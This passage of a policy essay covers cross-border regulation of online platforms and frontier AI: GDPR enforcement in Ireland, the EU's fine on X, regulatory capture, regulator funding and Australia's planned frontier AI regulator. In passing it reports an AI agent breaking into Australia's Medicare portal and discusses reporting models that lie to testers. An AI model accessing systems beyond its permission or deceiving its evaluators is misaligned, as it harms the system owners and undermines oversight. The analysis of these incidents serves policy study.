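Canada's experience suggests that trade threats can work. In June 2025, Canada dropped a digital services tax the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU fined X that December despite the threats, and Australia passed its Digital Duty of Care Act in November 2026. A tax is easier to abandon than a children's safety law, which voters support. Smith (2026) observed in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that the British Act displeases its supporters and critics at home, as well as politicians in Washington.

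### Free speech and its limits

Critics of foreign online safety rules worry about cases like that of a nurse in Ohio who posts a lawful opinion on an American forum. A regulator in London or Canberra, whom she cannot vote for, threatens the forum with a fine. The forum cannot afford a lawyer in every country where somebody might read her post, so it adopts the strictest rules it knows of and deletes the post everywhere, without giving her notice or a hearing. The Constitution forbids her own government from doing this.

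If Australia may decide what people worldwide can see online, Russia and Turkey will claim the same right, and many of their targets will be dissidents living abroad. Justice Kennett noted this concern in his reasons. Informal requests don't remove the problem, because a company that expects a fine will often delete a post after a regulator emails to ask. Inserra (2026) argues in *The GRANITE Act* that the bill would protect Americans' speech whatever their politics.

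Regulators reply that they are regulating a service sold in their own country. 4chan offered advertisers its British audience, and a company that earns money from British users should follow British rules when it serves them. Ofcom asks 4chan only to protect people in Britain, so the site can show American users the same content as before. American authorities have done much the same. In 2006 they arrested the chief executive of a British online gambling company while he was changing planes in Texas.

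Much of the 4chan dispute is also a weak test of free speech, because the largest fine was for having no age checks on pornography, and in June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring such checks on many pornographic sites. The regulators' reply seems right for rules that a site can follow country by country, but it doesn't justify eSafety's attempt in 2024 to decide what people outside Australia could watch.

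Country-by-country compliance can cut people off from lawful speech. A small forum, for example, may block British users because that is cheaper than writing a risk assessment. Ofcom could make this less common by requiring much less of small, low-risk forums.

### Ireland as lead authority

A regulator faces fewer of these difficulties when a company has a subsidiary in Dublin, because the regulator, the company and some of its assets are in the same country. The EU's lead authority system takes advantage of this, but it makes the whole Union depend on the speed and judgment of one national regulator.

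In 2021, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, called Ireland the bottleneck of GDPR enforcement and reported that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. Ireland's Data Protection Commission responded the following year that it had concluded about 65% of the cross-border complaints it led. The figures measure different things. A complaint counts as concluded if it ends with a company handing over someone's data, but a ruling on a platform's whole advertising model takes years and affects far more people.

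Other authorities have also thought Ireland too lenient. In several large cases they objected to its draft, and the European Data Protection Board made it impose more:

| Case | Ireland's proposed fine | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, information given to users | €30m to €50m | €225m |
| Facebook, legal basis for advertising | €28m to €36m | €210m |
| Meta, transfers to the United States | None | €1.2bn |

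In the Facebook case, Ireland had also accepted the company's argument that its contract with users allowed it to show them personalised advertising. The Board rejected that argument. Ireland did better at investigating these companies than at deciding what to do about them, so the other authorities' right to object was essential.

Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, used the law's urgent procedure to get around the delay. In July 2023 its data protection authority temporarily banned Meta's personalised advertising in Norway because Meta had not obeyed the earlier Irish decision. It then fined Meta a million kroner (about $100,000) a day. The authority asked the Board to make the ban permanent and extend it to the whole European Economic Area. In October the Board told Ireland to impose a ban across the area within two weeks, and Ireland did. Meta switched to asking users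 for consent and offered a paid version without the advertising.

Defenders of Ireland's Data Protection Commission point out that it gets the hardest cases because the companies chose to settle in Dublin, and that it has imposed more than half of all GDPR fines by value. They also say that working closely with companies prevents harm before a case begins. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after the commission said it had not received enough information about privacy. Google launched Bard a month later with changes, without an order from any regulator. This work is useful, but it depends on the company wanting to stay on good terms with the regulator, and outsiders cannot easily tell what either side conceded.

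### The Commission's fine on X

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission instead directly supervises the largest online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Ireland keeps a role in supervising smaller platforms, but it cannot hold up a case against one as large as X.

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the Act. It found that X misled users by selling blue ticks, which had once shown that an account was genuine, without properly checking who was behind each account. It also found that X's public library of advertisements was inadequate and that X obstructed researchers who were entitled to public data. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

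The Commission took two years, less time than all but one of the seven large Irish inquiries in the list of fines, and no other authority could send its draft back. But it had started with the simpler questions. Anyone can buy a blue tick and see what X checks. Judging how well a platform deals with illegal content and disinformation takes much more evidence, and the Commission left those parts of the case open.

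X's €120 million fine was about 5% of its 2024 revenue, close to the Act's maximum of 6% of a provider's worldwide turnover, though it was much smaller than Meta's €1.2 billion fine. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called X's fine an attack on the American people, and the visa bans followed less than three weeks later.

Central enforcement has its own weakness in such disputes, because the European Commission both fines X and negotiates Europe's trade with America. An Irish commissioner may worry about Irish jobs but does not negotiate tariffs. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the Commission had held back its decision on X during trade talks. The Commission maintains that trade does not affect its enforcement.

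For AI models, the EU has again chosen central enforcement, through the AI Office. Norway's authority can act on its own when the lead authority is slow, but this arrangement gives no national authority a similar power. The EU could at least give national authorities the right to demand a reasoned answer from the AI Office within a fixed time.

### Leverage over AI developers

A country can make a company comply with its orders even if the company has no office there, as Brazil did with X in 2024. X closed its Brazilian office that August in a dispute with the Supreme Court over orders to block accounts. The court then had internet providers block the whole platform. X blocked the accounts, appointed a legal representative, paid about $5 million in fines and was back online in Brazil by 8 October.

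X complied with Brazil's orders because it wanted access to its more than 20 million users there. Those users lost the platform for over five weeks, and the court threatened large daily fines for anyone who used a VPN to reach it. The court also froze the accounts of Starlink, a satellite company that Elon Musk controls along with X, though Starlink had not broken the orders. A regulator should not freeze a related company's accounts without strong evidence that the two companies are really one business.

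**Local revenue.** Suppose a frontier developer has annual revenue of $40 billion, with 3% from Australia and 25% from the EU, and keeps a quarter of the total as profit. These figures are invented, but the maximum fines are those set by the Australian Digital Duty of Care Act and the EU's AI Act.

| | Australia | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue there | $1.2bn | $10bn |
| Annual profit there | $300m | $2.5bn |
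| Maximum fine | $2bn (5% of worldwide revenue) | $1.2bn (3%) |
| Years of local profit needed to pay it | 6.7 | 0.5 |

The developer would probably pay in Europe but might prefer to leave Australia, unless it had assets there that a court could seize. A worldwide cap is still right, for the reasons that apply to Meta's challenge in London, but a medium-sized country should not expect to collect the maximum from a company that can leave. It would do better to act alongside other countries, so that leaving one market does not end enforcement.

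Companies do sometimes withdraw a service rather than comply. In August 2023 Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers under a new law. Google threatened to do the same, but agreed to pay C$100 million a year because news mattered more to its search engine than to Meta's platforms. Losing a frontier model would hurt a country more than losing news on Facebook, because hospitals and software companies might have built their systems on it, and the developer would know this when it negotiated.

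**Offices and data centres.** A company with a local office has staff the regulator can question and property it can seize. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain can less easily ignore Google, and Google would find it harder to leave. 4chan does not pay its fines, whereas Meta, which also has offices in London, is arguing in the High Court about penalties of an "unprecedented level of magnitude", as Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula* reported.

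A data centre is worth more and is much harder to move, but AI developers often rent theirs. If another company owns the building and chips, seizing them would punish the wrong company. A court could still order the operator to cut off a developer's access. This would put strong pressure on a developer that was training its next model there, but it would have little effect if the developer could move the work within days to a data centre elsewhere, such as in Texas.

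Public contracts avoid many of the legal problems. A government buying AI services can require the developer to report break-ins within 72 hours, submit to tests and pay an agreed sum if it doesn't comply. American courts enforce ordinary foreign commercial judgments far more readily than foreign fines, so a government may be able to collect money owed under a well-drafted contract when it couldn't collect a fine. Contracts don't reach developers who don't want government business, and a ministry that depends on one company's model will hesitate to end the contract.

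**Downloadable models.** In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of DeepSeek's app suspended. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that told Italy European law didn't apply to it, then admitted that it had not taken proper account of Korean law, appointed a local agent, and returned to the app stores in April. But the regulator's leverage was limited to the app, and it had none over the copies of DeepSeek's weights that people had already downloaded.

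A country can regulate the local businesses that run such a model and ask websites within its jurisdiction to stop hosting the weights. These steps would reduce ordinary use but would not stop a criminal who already has a copy.

OpenAI had customers in Australia and wanted more when it apologised to the country for the Medicare breach. A developer that sold nothing there could have ignored the prime minister. Blocking that developer's service would not have helped, because the developer would have had no Australian users to lose and its agent could still have come in through a public website.

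A duty to appoint a local representative would settle Ofcom's argument with 4chan about email. The EU's AI Act already requires foreign developers to appoint a representative before they put a general-purpose model on the European market. The supervisor could also require a deposit from large developers that want to sell in its market, so that it could collect a fine without an American court. Neither measure works for a model that the developer uses only in its own country.

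In that case, Australia would need help from the developer's own government. Privacy regulators have cooperated this way before. After hackers stole the records of Ashley Madison, a Canadian dating site for married people, in 2015, the Canadian and Australian authorities investigated together and shared information with the FTC. The company gave binding promises in both countries and paid $1.6 million in the United States. An agreement to cooperate on AI incidents should be easier to reach with the United States than one on online speech, because American hospitals and agencies are just as exposed to a foreign developer's agents. The agreement would need to cover accidents, because American law on computer break-ins mostly punishes intentional access, and the developer may not have known what its agent was doing.

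## Keeping a regulator independent, staffed and funded

In October 2025 Niamh Sweeney, a former lobbyist for Facebook and WhatsApp, became one of the three commissioners who run Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Campaigners saw the appointment as a sign of regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour the interests of those it regulates. Whether they were right depends on what counts as evidence of capture, which researchers have debated for decades.

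### How capture happens

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They can do this without bribing anyone. A safety rule may cost five companies a great deal and help millions of people a little each, so the companies have far more reason than any member of the public to hire experts and attend every meeting.

| Route | How it works | Evidence that would show it |
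|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Officials go easy on a company that once employed them or might do so | Milder decisions for those companies than for similar ones |
| Information | The regulator knows the industry mainly from what companies tell it | Company claims that reappear unchecked in official decisions |
| Shared outlook | Officials mix with industry staff and come to see problems as they do | Officials accept an argument from industry after rejecting an equally good one from outsiders |
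| National economic interest | The government wants the companies' taxes and investment | Weaker enforcement after ministers intervene |

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, set a demanding standard for proving regulatory capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which he edited with David Moss. Someone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted to cause that shift. A lenient decision isn't enough to prove capture, because the regulator may have been short of money or may have been right.

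Research on whether regulators go easy on future employers gives mixed results. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher enforcers. Winning cases shows potential employers a lawyer's skill, but an examiner who rejects a firm's applications mostly annoys it.

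The best evidence so far on regulatory capture in AI is about what experts fear. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Kevin Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy specialists. Fifteen mentioned companies' influence over the policy agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. These numbers count opinions, so they don't measure how often capture occurs.

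The EU's AI Act is a more concrete case. In 2023 *Time* published a document in which OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and some of the changes it wanted later appeared in the Act's text. Later that year France, Germany and Italy argued for leaving such models to codes of conduct. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, had by then become an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a promising French AI company. This looks like two of the routes at once, jobs and national interest. But other people made the same arguments sincerely, and the final Act included binding duties for these models.

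### What the Irish case proves

The Irish government chose Sweeney after an open competition. Max Schrems, who runs the campaign group noyb, objected that a Big Tech lobbyist would be policing Big Tech. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission that the process had not guaranteed the independence that EU law requires. *Politico* reported that the selection panel had included a lawyer who had worked for large technology companies. The Commission replied that member states choose their own commissioners.

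Ireland's Data Protection Commission defended its record before a parliamentary committee in February 2026, when Des Hogan described the strength of the platforms' legal teams. A regulator facing those teams could use someone who knows how Meta prepares for an investigation, but that is a stronger reason to hire such a person as an adviser than to let them vote on the outcome.

Under Carpenter's standard, the appointment proves very little. It shows that the government did not consider years of lobbying for Meta disqualifying, but not that any decision has changed. The lenient drafts that other European authorities overruled date from 2020 to 2022, long before Sweeney arrived. Since then, the commission has fined Google €403 million and opened its inquiry into Grok, but neither case concerns her former employer. Meta's cases will be a better test if the commission publishes whether she took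 part in them. If its drafts became more lenient, or other authorities objected to them more often, that would be real evidence of a change.

The older record of Ireland's Data Protection Commission is more troubling. The commission accepted Facebook's argument that the company's contract with users justified personalised advertising, and noyb reported in 2021 that the two had met about ten times to discuss Facebook's plans before the GDPR took effect. This suggests capture through information or a shared outlook, but a cautious regulator that expected to lose in court might have acted the same way. Slow appeals are enough to explain most of the commission's uncollected fines.

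Ten companies, mostly American multinationals, pay more than half of Ireland's corporation tax. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to recover €13 billion in tax from Apple, and Ireland fought the order in court alongside Apple for eight years. The data protection commissioners had no part in that case, but the government that fought it also appoints them and sets their budget, so Ireland's economic interest in multinationals could influence them too, whether or not it has.

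### Regulators who used to work for the companies

Julie Inman Grant spent 22 years in the technology industry before running eSafety, according to Women's Agenda's *‘Outragement’* (2026). She held public policy jobs at Microsoft, Twitter and Adobe (Improve the News Foundation's *Julie Inman Grant*), so her résumé looks much like Sweeney's. The encyclopedia entry *Julie Inman Grant* quotes her as saying that she brought the idea of "Safety by Design" to Microsoft, which means building protections into a product from the start. As commissioner, she promoted the idea to the whole industry.

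Her office has acted against her former employers. In its first transparency report, in December 2022, it criticised Microsoft for not checking files stored in OneDrive for known child abuse images, even though Microsoft had helped to invent the standard software for doing so. Someone who has worked in such a company is more likely to ask why it doesn't use its own tool. eSafety also pursued X, formerly Twitter, through the courts for years. That is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because Elon Musk had bought the company and dismissed much of its staff, and Inman Grant had no obvious reason to be loyal to the new owner.

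Ireland made another such appointment in November 2026. The *Statement on the appointment of Sinéad McSweeney as Online Safety Commissioner* (2026), from the country's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, presented her decade at Twitter as a source of "deep understanding" of how platforms work. Irish Legal News' *Sinéad McSweeney appointed Ireland’s Online Safety Commissioner* reported that she had also spent eight years in senior police roles and won the post in an open competition. The Irish Times' *Former Twitter executive to become State’s next online safety commissioner* (2026) noted that she settled a High Court action against Twitter in 2022. A former employee may therefore be biased against a company or in its favour. Either way, the sensible rule is to keep her out of cases about that company for a few years and let her work on the others.

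### Pressure from ministers, company owners and the public

Regulators can also lose their independence to politicians who want a quick result. In November 2024 Australia's parliament passed the under-16 social media ban about a week after the government introduced it, and the public had about a day to send comments to the Senate inquiry. eSafety then had to implement the ban. In *Minister filleted over lunch on Labor’s deficient social media ban*, the opposition senator Sarah Henderson quoted the eSafety commissioner, Inman Grant, as telling a newspaper that the ban was "a very blunt force approach" and gave her "very thin scaffolding". Henderson used the interview to attack the minister, but the remarks show that Inman Grant felt free to criticise the law her own government was proudest of.

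British ministers were just as impatient over Grok. When Ofcom opened its case in January 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that victims would not accept any delay. A minister can fairly say that in public, since Ofcom still decided what to investigate and how. The government went much further in January 2025, when it pushed out the competition regulator's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, because it wanted the regulator to focus more on economic growth. His interim replacement, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business. The remaining staff could understand from this what the government wanted without being told how to decide a particular case.

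In Australia, politicians have also questioned how much power the regulator should have. The Spectator Australia reported in 2025 that Melissa McIntosh, then the shadow communications minister, wanted an inquiry into the commissioner's powers, and that Labor and the Greens had blocked an earlier attempt. The opposition's complaint about the draft duty of care, however, was that it left too much power with the communications minister, according to the Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*. Both are proper subjects for a parliament to examine. An inquiry threatens independence only if politicians use it to influence a pending case, and a regulator that can order people's posts removed should expect regular scrutiny.

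Company owners can also put pressure on regulators through their users. After Musk called Inman Grant a "censorship commissar", users directed 75,000 posts at her within 24 hours, most of them abusive or threatening, according to SBS's *eSafety Commissioner says she's received death threats over social media ban* (2026). People have also published private details about her and her family. She said that the more people target her, the more she digs in, and pointed out that members of parliament get security protection that regulators don't.

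That is brave, but it is a poor basis for an institution. The next commissioner may have young children and decide not to pursue the case. An official who refuses to back down may also start to judge the company more harshly than the evidence justifies, and the company's lawyers will certainly argue that she has.

### Staff and money

eSafety had about 67 staff and an annual budget of around A$25 million when the Online Safety Act took effect in 2022, as InnovationAus reported. The 2023 federal budget raised the permanent part of its funding from A$10.3 million to A$42.5 million a year. The Irish and AI Office figures below come from those bodies, and the Ofcom cost comes from a 2023 report by Britain's National Audit Office. The current eSafety figure is a journalist's estimate in Women's Agenda.

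| Body | Staff | Money | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety | Supplied by the media regulator, ACMA | About A$50m a year (2026) | Australian taxpayers |
| Ofcom, online safety only | About 500 | £169m expected in total up to March 2025 | Large online services, through fees |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | About 250 (2024) | About €28m (2024) | Irish taxpayers |
| AI Office | More than 125 (2025) | €46.5m at launch (2024) | The EU budget |

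Only some of the AI Office staff counted in the table supervise advanced models. Others fund research or help European companies adopt AI. Because the office both supervises and promotes AI, it faces its own version of the conflict over national economic interest.

Women's Agenda compared eSafety's budget with the US$2.4 trillion combined value of the five companies it was investigating over the under-16 rule. A company can't spend its market value on a lawsuit, so it would be more useful to know how many cases a regulator can afford to fight at once. If a contested case costs A$3 million a year in lawyers and experts (an invented but plausible figure), five would take A$15 million, nearly a third of eSafety's budget, and the office would still have to answer complaints from bullied children. A company needs only to be willing to fight. Inman Grant described opponents who "throw money at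 litigation and lobbying", and a regulator in her position will tend to settle.

eSafety doesn't fully control its own staff either. It has no ongoing employees and draws on the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), according to the encyclopedia entry *eSafety Commissioner*. This saves a small agency from running its own payroll and computers. But if ACMA has a busy year, the two agencies compete for the same people.

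### Taxes or levies

A regulator funded from general taxation depends on the finance ministry, which can punish it for an unwelcome decision by freezing its budget without having to explain why. A levy on the industry avoids this dependence and makes companies pay for their own supervision. Ofcom now charges fees to services with revenue of at least £250 million worldwide and at least £10 million in Britain. Ireland's media regulator also uses a levy.

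Levies can make a regulator dependent on the companies it supervises. The American Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the savings banks it supervised, and one of them, Washington Mutual, supplied at least an eighth of its revenue in the years before the bank collapsed in 2008. Banks could also change regulators by changing their legal form. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. An AI supervisor could easily be in the same position, with one developer paying, say, 40% of its costs and hinting that it might move.

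Companies can also challenge the fee formula, as Meta has done in London. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fees that the European Commission had charged Meta and TikTok under the Digital Services Act, because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. The EU's fee model would also suit frontier AI poorly. The law caps the fee at 0.05% of a provider's worldwide profit, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing, and a frontier developer can lose billions while training very capable models.

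The two methods work best together. Parliament would fix the supervisor's budget for five years, and the treasury would pay it and then recover the cost from developers. If a developer left or sued, the supervisor would still be paid while the treasury waited for its money. Basing the levy on the computing power used for training would reach developers without profits or sales. If the supervisor cost $200 million a year and the industry had $100 billion in revenue, the levy would be 0.2% of revenue.

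Australia hasn't decided whether to recover the costs of its online safety regulator, eSafety, from industry. In the *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2026), ministers supported proper resources for eSafety but only "noted" the cost-recovery proposal, meaning they wanted more analysis.

### One commissioner or several

The Australian Government's *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2025), by the former consumer regulator Delia Rickard, also recommended replacing the single commissioner with an Online Safety Commission. It argued that a commission would make better decisions as the work grew more complex. The commission would start with a chair, a deputy and one other member, and could grow to nine members.

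The government supported this "in principle" in April 2026 and said it would consider options for the change. It only noted the recommendation that eSafety become a standalone agency, so the new members might still have to borrow their staff from ACMA. In October the change was still a possibility (McConvey, 2026, *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement*). The duty of care law that passed in November gave its new powers to the eSafety Commissioner, according to So.

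Inman Grant is leaving. MLex's *Australian e-safety commissioner reappointed for a further five years* dates from January 2022, when the Online Safety Act took effect, so her term ends around January 2027. If the government appoints another single commissioner for five years before moving to a commission, that move may become harder.

A board makes capture more difficult because a company has to win over a majority. Suppose that each member independently has a 20% chance of leaning towards the industry. The chance that such members control the decision is then:

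- 20% with one commissioner
- about 10% with a board of three
- about 6% with a board of five

These figures overstate the benefit of a board, because members are rarely independent of one another. If the same minister picks all five from the same few firms, the risk could stay close to 20%. A board is more useful when different people choose its members and their terms end in different years.

A board also makes it easier for a commissioner to step aside from a case. If a sole commissioner once worked for the company under investigation, or has received death threats from its supporters, nobody of equal rank can take over. On a board of three, the other two can still decide, but they may split evenly, so five would be safer. Ireland had a single data protection commissioner until 2024.

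The main argument for a single commissioner is that one person can act quickly. The public also knows whom to blame. Italy's emergency procedure is a reasonable compromise, since the president can act alone at first but needs the board's approval afterwards.

Neither design protects a regulator from a government that can dismiss its members. The FTC has five seats, and no party may hold more than three. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both of its Democratic members, which left only Republicans. European law gives regulators more protection. Hungary ended its data protection commissioner's term early when it reorganised the office, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this had broken EU law. Australia should consider this case when it reorganises eSafety, because a government can remove an office-holder by abolishing the office.

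### Why AI makes all this harder

An AI regulator needs staff who can evaluate frontier models, and most people with that skill work for the companies that build them. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, which is high for the civil service. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, roughly eight times the institute's top advertised salary.

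The British institute has still hired very good people. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and its technology chief, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, the first head of the American equivalent, joined Anthropic in 2025. None of these moves is sinister, and a supervisor that refused to hire from industry would know much less. But if half its staff expect to work at one of three companies within two years, they will probably hesitate to antagonize those companies.

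Inspectors' shares in the companies they used to work for are a bigger problem than their old friendships there. Suppose an inspector still holds $2 million of stock in a former employer, and a new testing rule would lower its value by a tenth. The inspector would lose $200,000, more than a year's pay. Staying out of that company's cases wouldn't remove the conflict, because the rule applies to every developer. The inspector would have to sell, which can be difficult when the company is private and decides when its employees may sell.

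Governments are also becoming customers of AI developers. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to American federal agencies for a dollar. A government that runs its benefits system on a developer's model will be reluctant to see that model withdrawn, so the department that buys AI should have no say over the regulator. The regulator will also want to use AI to read thousands of pages of company documents. If it uses a model on the developer's servers, it may reveal to the developer what its inspectors are looking for. It could instead run a downloadable model on its own computers, even if that model is somewhat worse.

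Philanthropies offer help as well as companies. In 2023 *Politico* reported that a group funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, was paying the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices. A supervisor short of staff will be tempted by such offers, but it should pay its own people, because whoever pays them will have some influence over which risks they study, even if the cause is good.

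### Safeguards

Irish lobbying law makes some senior officials wait a year before lobbying their former colleagues, but it does nothing about lobbyists who become officials. An AI supervisor needs rules for both directions, along with protection from its own government:

- **Cooling-off periods.** New staff would stay out of cases about a former employer for two years and sell their shares in every developer. Those who leave could take any job at once, but could not deal with the supervisor on a company's behalf for a year or two. A ban on all industry work would put off the best applicants, unless the supervisor paid them to wait.
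- **Published contacts.** Besides the list of its meetings with developers, the supervisor would publish each commissioner's past employers and the cases they stayed out of. When it adopts wording that a company proposed, it should say so.
- **Outside appeal.** In July 2025 an Australian tribunal overturned eSafety's order to X to remove a post about a transgender man, because the post did not meet the legal test for abuse. Without that appeal, the mistake would have stood.
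- **Appeals against doing nothing.** Under the GDPR, people can go to court if an authority ignores their complaint for three months. This is the most direct remedy for capture, since a captured regulator mostly fails to act. For AI, the right should extend to researchers and to owners of systems that an agent has broken into.
- **Secure funding and terms.** The budget would run for five years, with a reserve for litigation that the supervisor could not spend on anything else. Commissioners would serve one fixed term, and only a court could remove them, for misconduct or incapacity.
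- **Personal security.** Officials who decide cases about powerful people should get the same protection as members of parliament, including for their families.

Appeals help only if people know about them. In *Albanese government must investigate misuse of eSafety Commissioner's powers*, Henderson accused eSafety of failing to tell the subjects of complaints that they could appeal. Informal requests make this worse, because a platform may delete a post without a formal decision that can be appealed. The Australian government supports, in principle, a clause confirming that such requests are lawful. It should add a duty to tell the person who wrote the post about the request. An AI supervisor will make informal requests too, perhaps asking a developer over the phone to delay a release. It should record each request in writing and publish it once the danger has passed.

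## Choosing a body to supervise frontier AI and giving it powers

In July 2026 the Australian government wanted its existing regulators to deal with AI, each in its own field. Four months later it planned a new regulator for frontier AI companies. Broadly, a government can choose among four arrangements:

- extend the powers of existing bodies, such as eSafety or Britain's Information Commissioner
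- create a regulator that deals only with AI
- put one central body in charge of many countries or states, as the EU has done with the AI Office
- require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and rely on auditors they hire voluntarily to check the rest

Countries can mix these, as Australia plans to do with eSafety and its new regulator.

### Australia's change of plan

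Australia had already considered and dropped a broader AI law. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at the Queensland University of Technology, wrote that the government spent two and a half years consulting on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, then abandoned them after a cabinet reshuffle in May 2025. That August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, also recommended against them, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026). It preferred to rely on existing laws and worried that mandatory guardrails would hold back innovation. The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing regulators and set up an AI Safety Institute to help them. The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe* called this "a whole-of-government approach".

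Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, made the best case for this approach in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech in Sydney on 7 July 2026. AI will be in hospitals, workplaces and shops, which already have regulators with legal powers and years of experience. Charlton promised "faster rules, applied by regulators who already understand their sectors". A medicines regulator knows how a wrong diagnosis harms a patient, which a new AI agency would have to learn. The institute would test models and advise the other agencies "without being a regulator itself". Charlton said elsewhere that it would also assign each new risk to an agency, so that no agency could leave the problem to another.

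Britain works in a similar way. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) described Britain's approach as less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than America's. *How will regulators enable safe AI powered innovation*, a letter from the British ministries DSIT and DBT, asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI and to report on them every year. They include the aviation and medicines regulators and Natural England, which looks after wildlife and landscapes. These bodies mostly oversee organisations that use AI. An aviation regulator can check how an airline uses a model, but has no particular reason to inspect the company that trained it.

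In the same speech, Charlton said the time to deal with misbehaving AI was "while it's still confined to the testing lab". OpenAI's agent had entered the Medicare portal nineteen days earlier, but the government did not yet know. OpenAI reported the breach by emailing a generic public inbox, according to *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026). OpenAI deserves most of the blame for that, but under the whole-of-government approach it was also unclear whom the company should have told, since the files did not belong to any patient, worker or child whom an existing regulator protected.

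The government had begun to change course before it learned of the breach. On 15 July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised mandatory national AI Standards and set up an Office of AI in his department to design them. The details released that day were mostly about data centres' use of power and water and about artists' copyright. The Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026) mentioned safety as one of several requirements that the standards would make easier to verify. Australian Government ministers then issued a joint release listing safety priorities, most of which Fraser recognised as policies that had been pending for months or years.

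Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, had already criticised the government's approach as hands-off. In Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales argued that existing laws would not be enough, though he did not mind whether new protections came in one act or several.

After the breach became public, a parliamentary committee with members from both main parties wanted to go further. In an October letter to Albanese, it recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted security agencies to see new models early, as a condition for training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would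 support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

On 10 November the government announced the regulator and six duties for frontier AI companies.

| Duty | What the government has still to settle |
|---|---|
| Keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment | Whether this covers development outside Australia |
| Identify and manage serious risks | Which risks count, and who decides that a company has done enough |
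| Report incidents to the government quickly | The deadline, and whether a model's misbehaviour counts if it breaks into nothing |
| Allow independent assessments of models | When they happen, and how much access the assessors get |
| Publish a safety and security framework | What it has to contain |
| Keep up with new standards as the technology changes | Who can change the standards, and with how much notice |

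The sixth duty could be the most useful, because it would let the regulator deal with a new kind of system without waiting for Parliament. It would also give the regulator a lot of discretion, so the law should require it to consult before changing a standard.

News reports differed on the reporting duty. According to ABC News, companies would have to report "misaligned behavior", meaning behaviour that conflicts with the companies' intentions. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) treated such reports as a proposal separate from the review of the breach. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reported that the review only asked officials to consider a reporting rule and created no duty. The difference would matter if a model lied to its testers but never accessed an outside computer.

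Under the November plan, the AI Safety Institute will assess the models, and the new regulator can penalise a company that refuses. The institute has useful connections, including agreements signed in May with its British and Canadian counterparts to share testing methods. But its budget is A$29.9 million over four years, about A$7.5 million a year. That would pay for 25 specialists at A$300,000 each, with nothing left for computing power.

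The change could also make developers less open with the institute, because its test results could lead to a penalty. The regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the institute to pass on everything from compulsory assessments, but letting it keep the results of voluntary research tests to itself unless it finds a serious danger. The institute also belongs to the industry department, which wants AI companies to invest in Australia, so the regulator should decide which models the institute assesses and when.

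The main argument for a dedicated regulator is that it would be responsible for incidents that fall between existing agencies, and developers would know whom to call. It could also hire a team that understands frontier models, whereas the alternative is to spread a few experts across a dozen agencies. But it would supervise perhaps ten companies and meet the same people every week, so it would be more exposed to capture than eSafety, which deals with a much larger industry. Its work would sometimes overlap with eSafety's, for example if a companion chatbot built on a frontier model encouraged self-harm. eSafety could handle the chatbot and the AI regulator the model behind it, provided the law lets them share evidence.

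If the AI regulator takes as long to set up as the digital duty of care, it will start work around the end of 2029. The government committed to that duty in late 2024, Parliament passed it two years later, and eSafety's new investigative powers are unlikely to start before the end of 2027. In July the government expected to introduce legislation for the AI Standards early in 2027, but in November it gave no date for the safety duties, and EconoTimes reported that more consultation would come before any drafting.

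The parliamentary committee's final report, released two weeks after the announcement, made more than 40 recommendations. One was for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI alongside the regulator, according to *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* (Gupta, 2026). Such a committee could press the government for a bill in the meantime, and later ask the regulator why it had or hadn't acted.

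### The AI Office's powers and first cases

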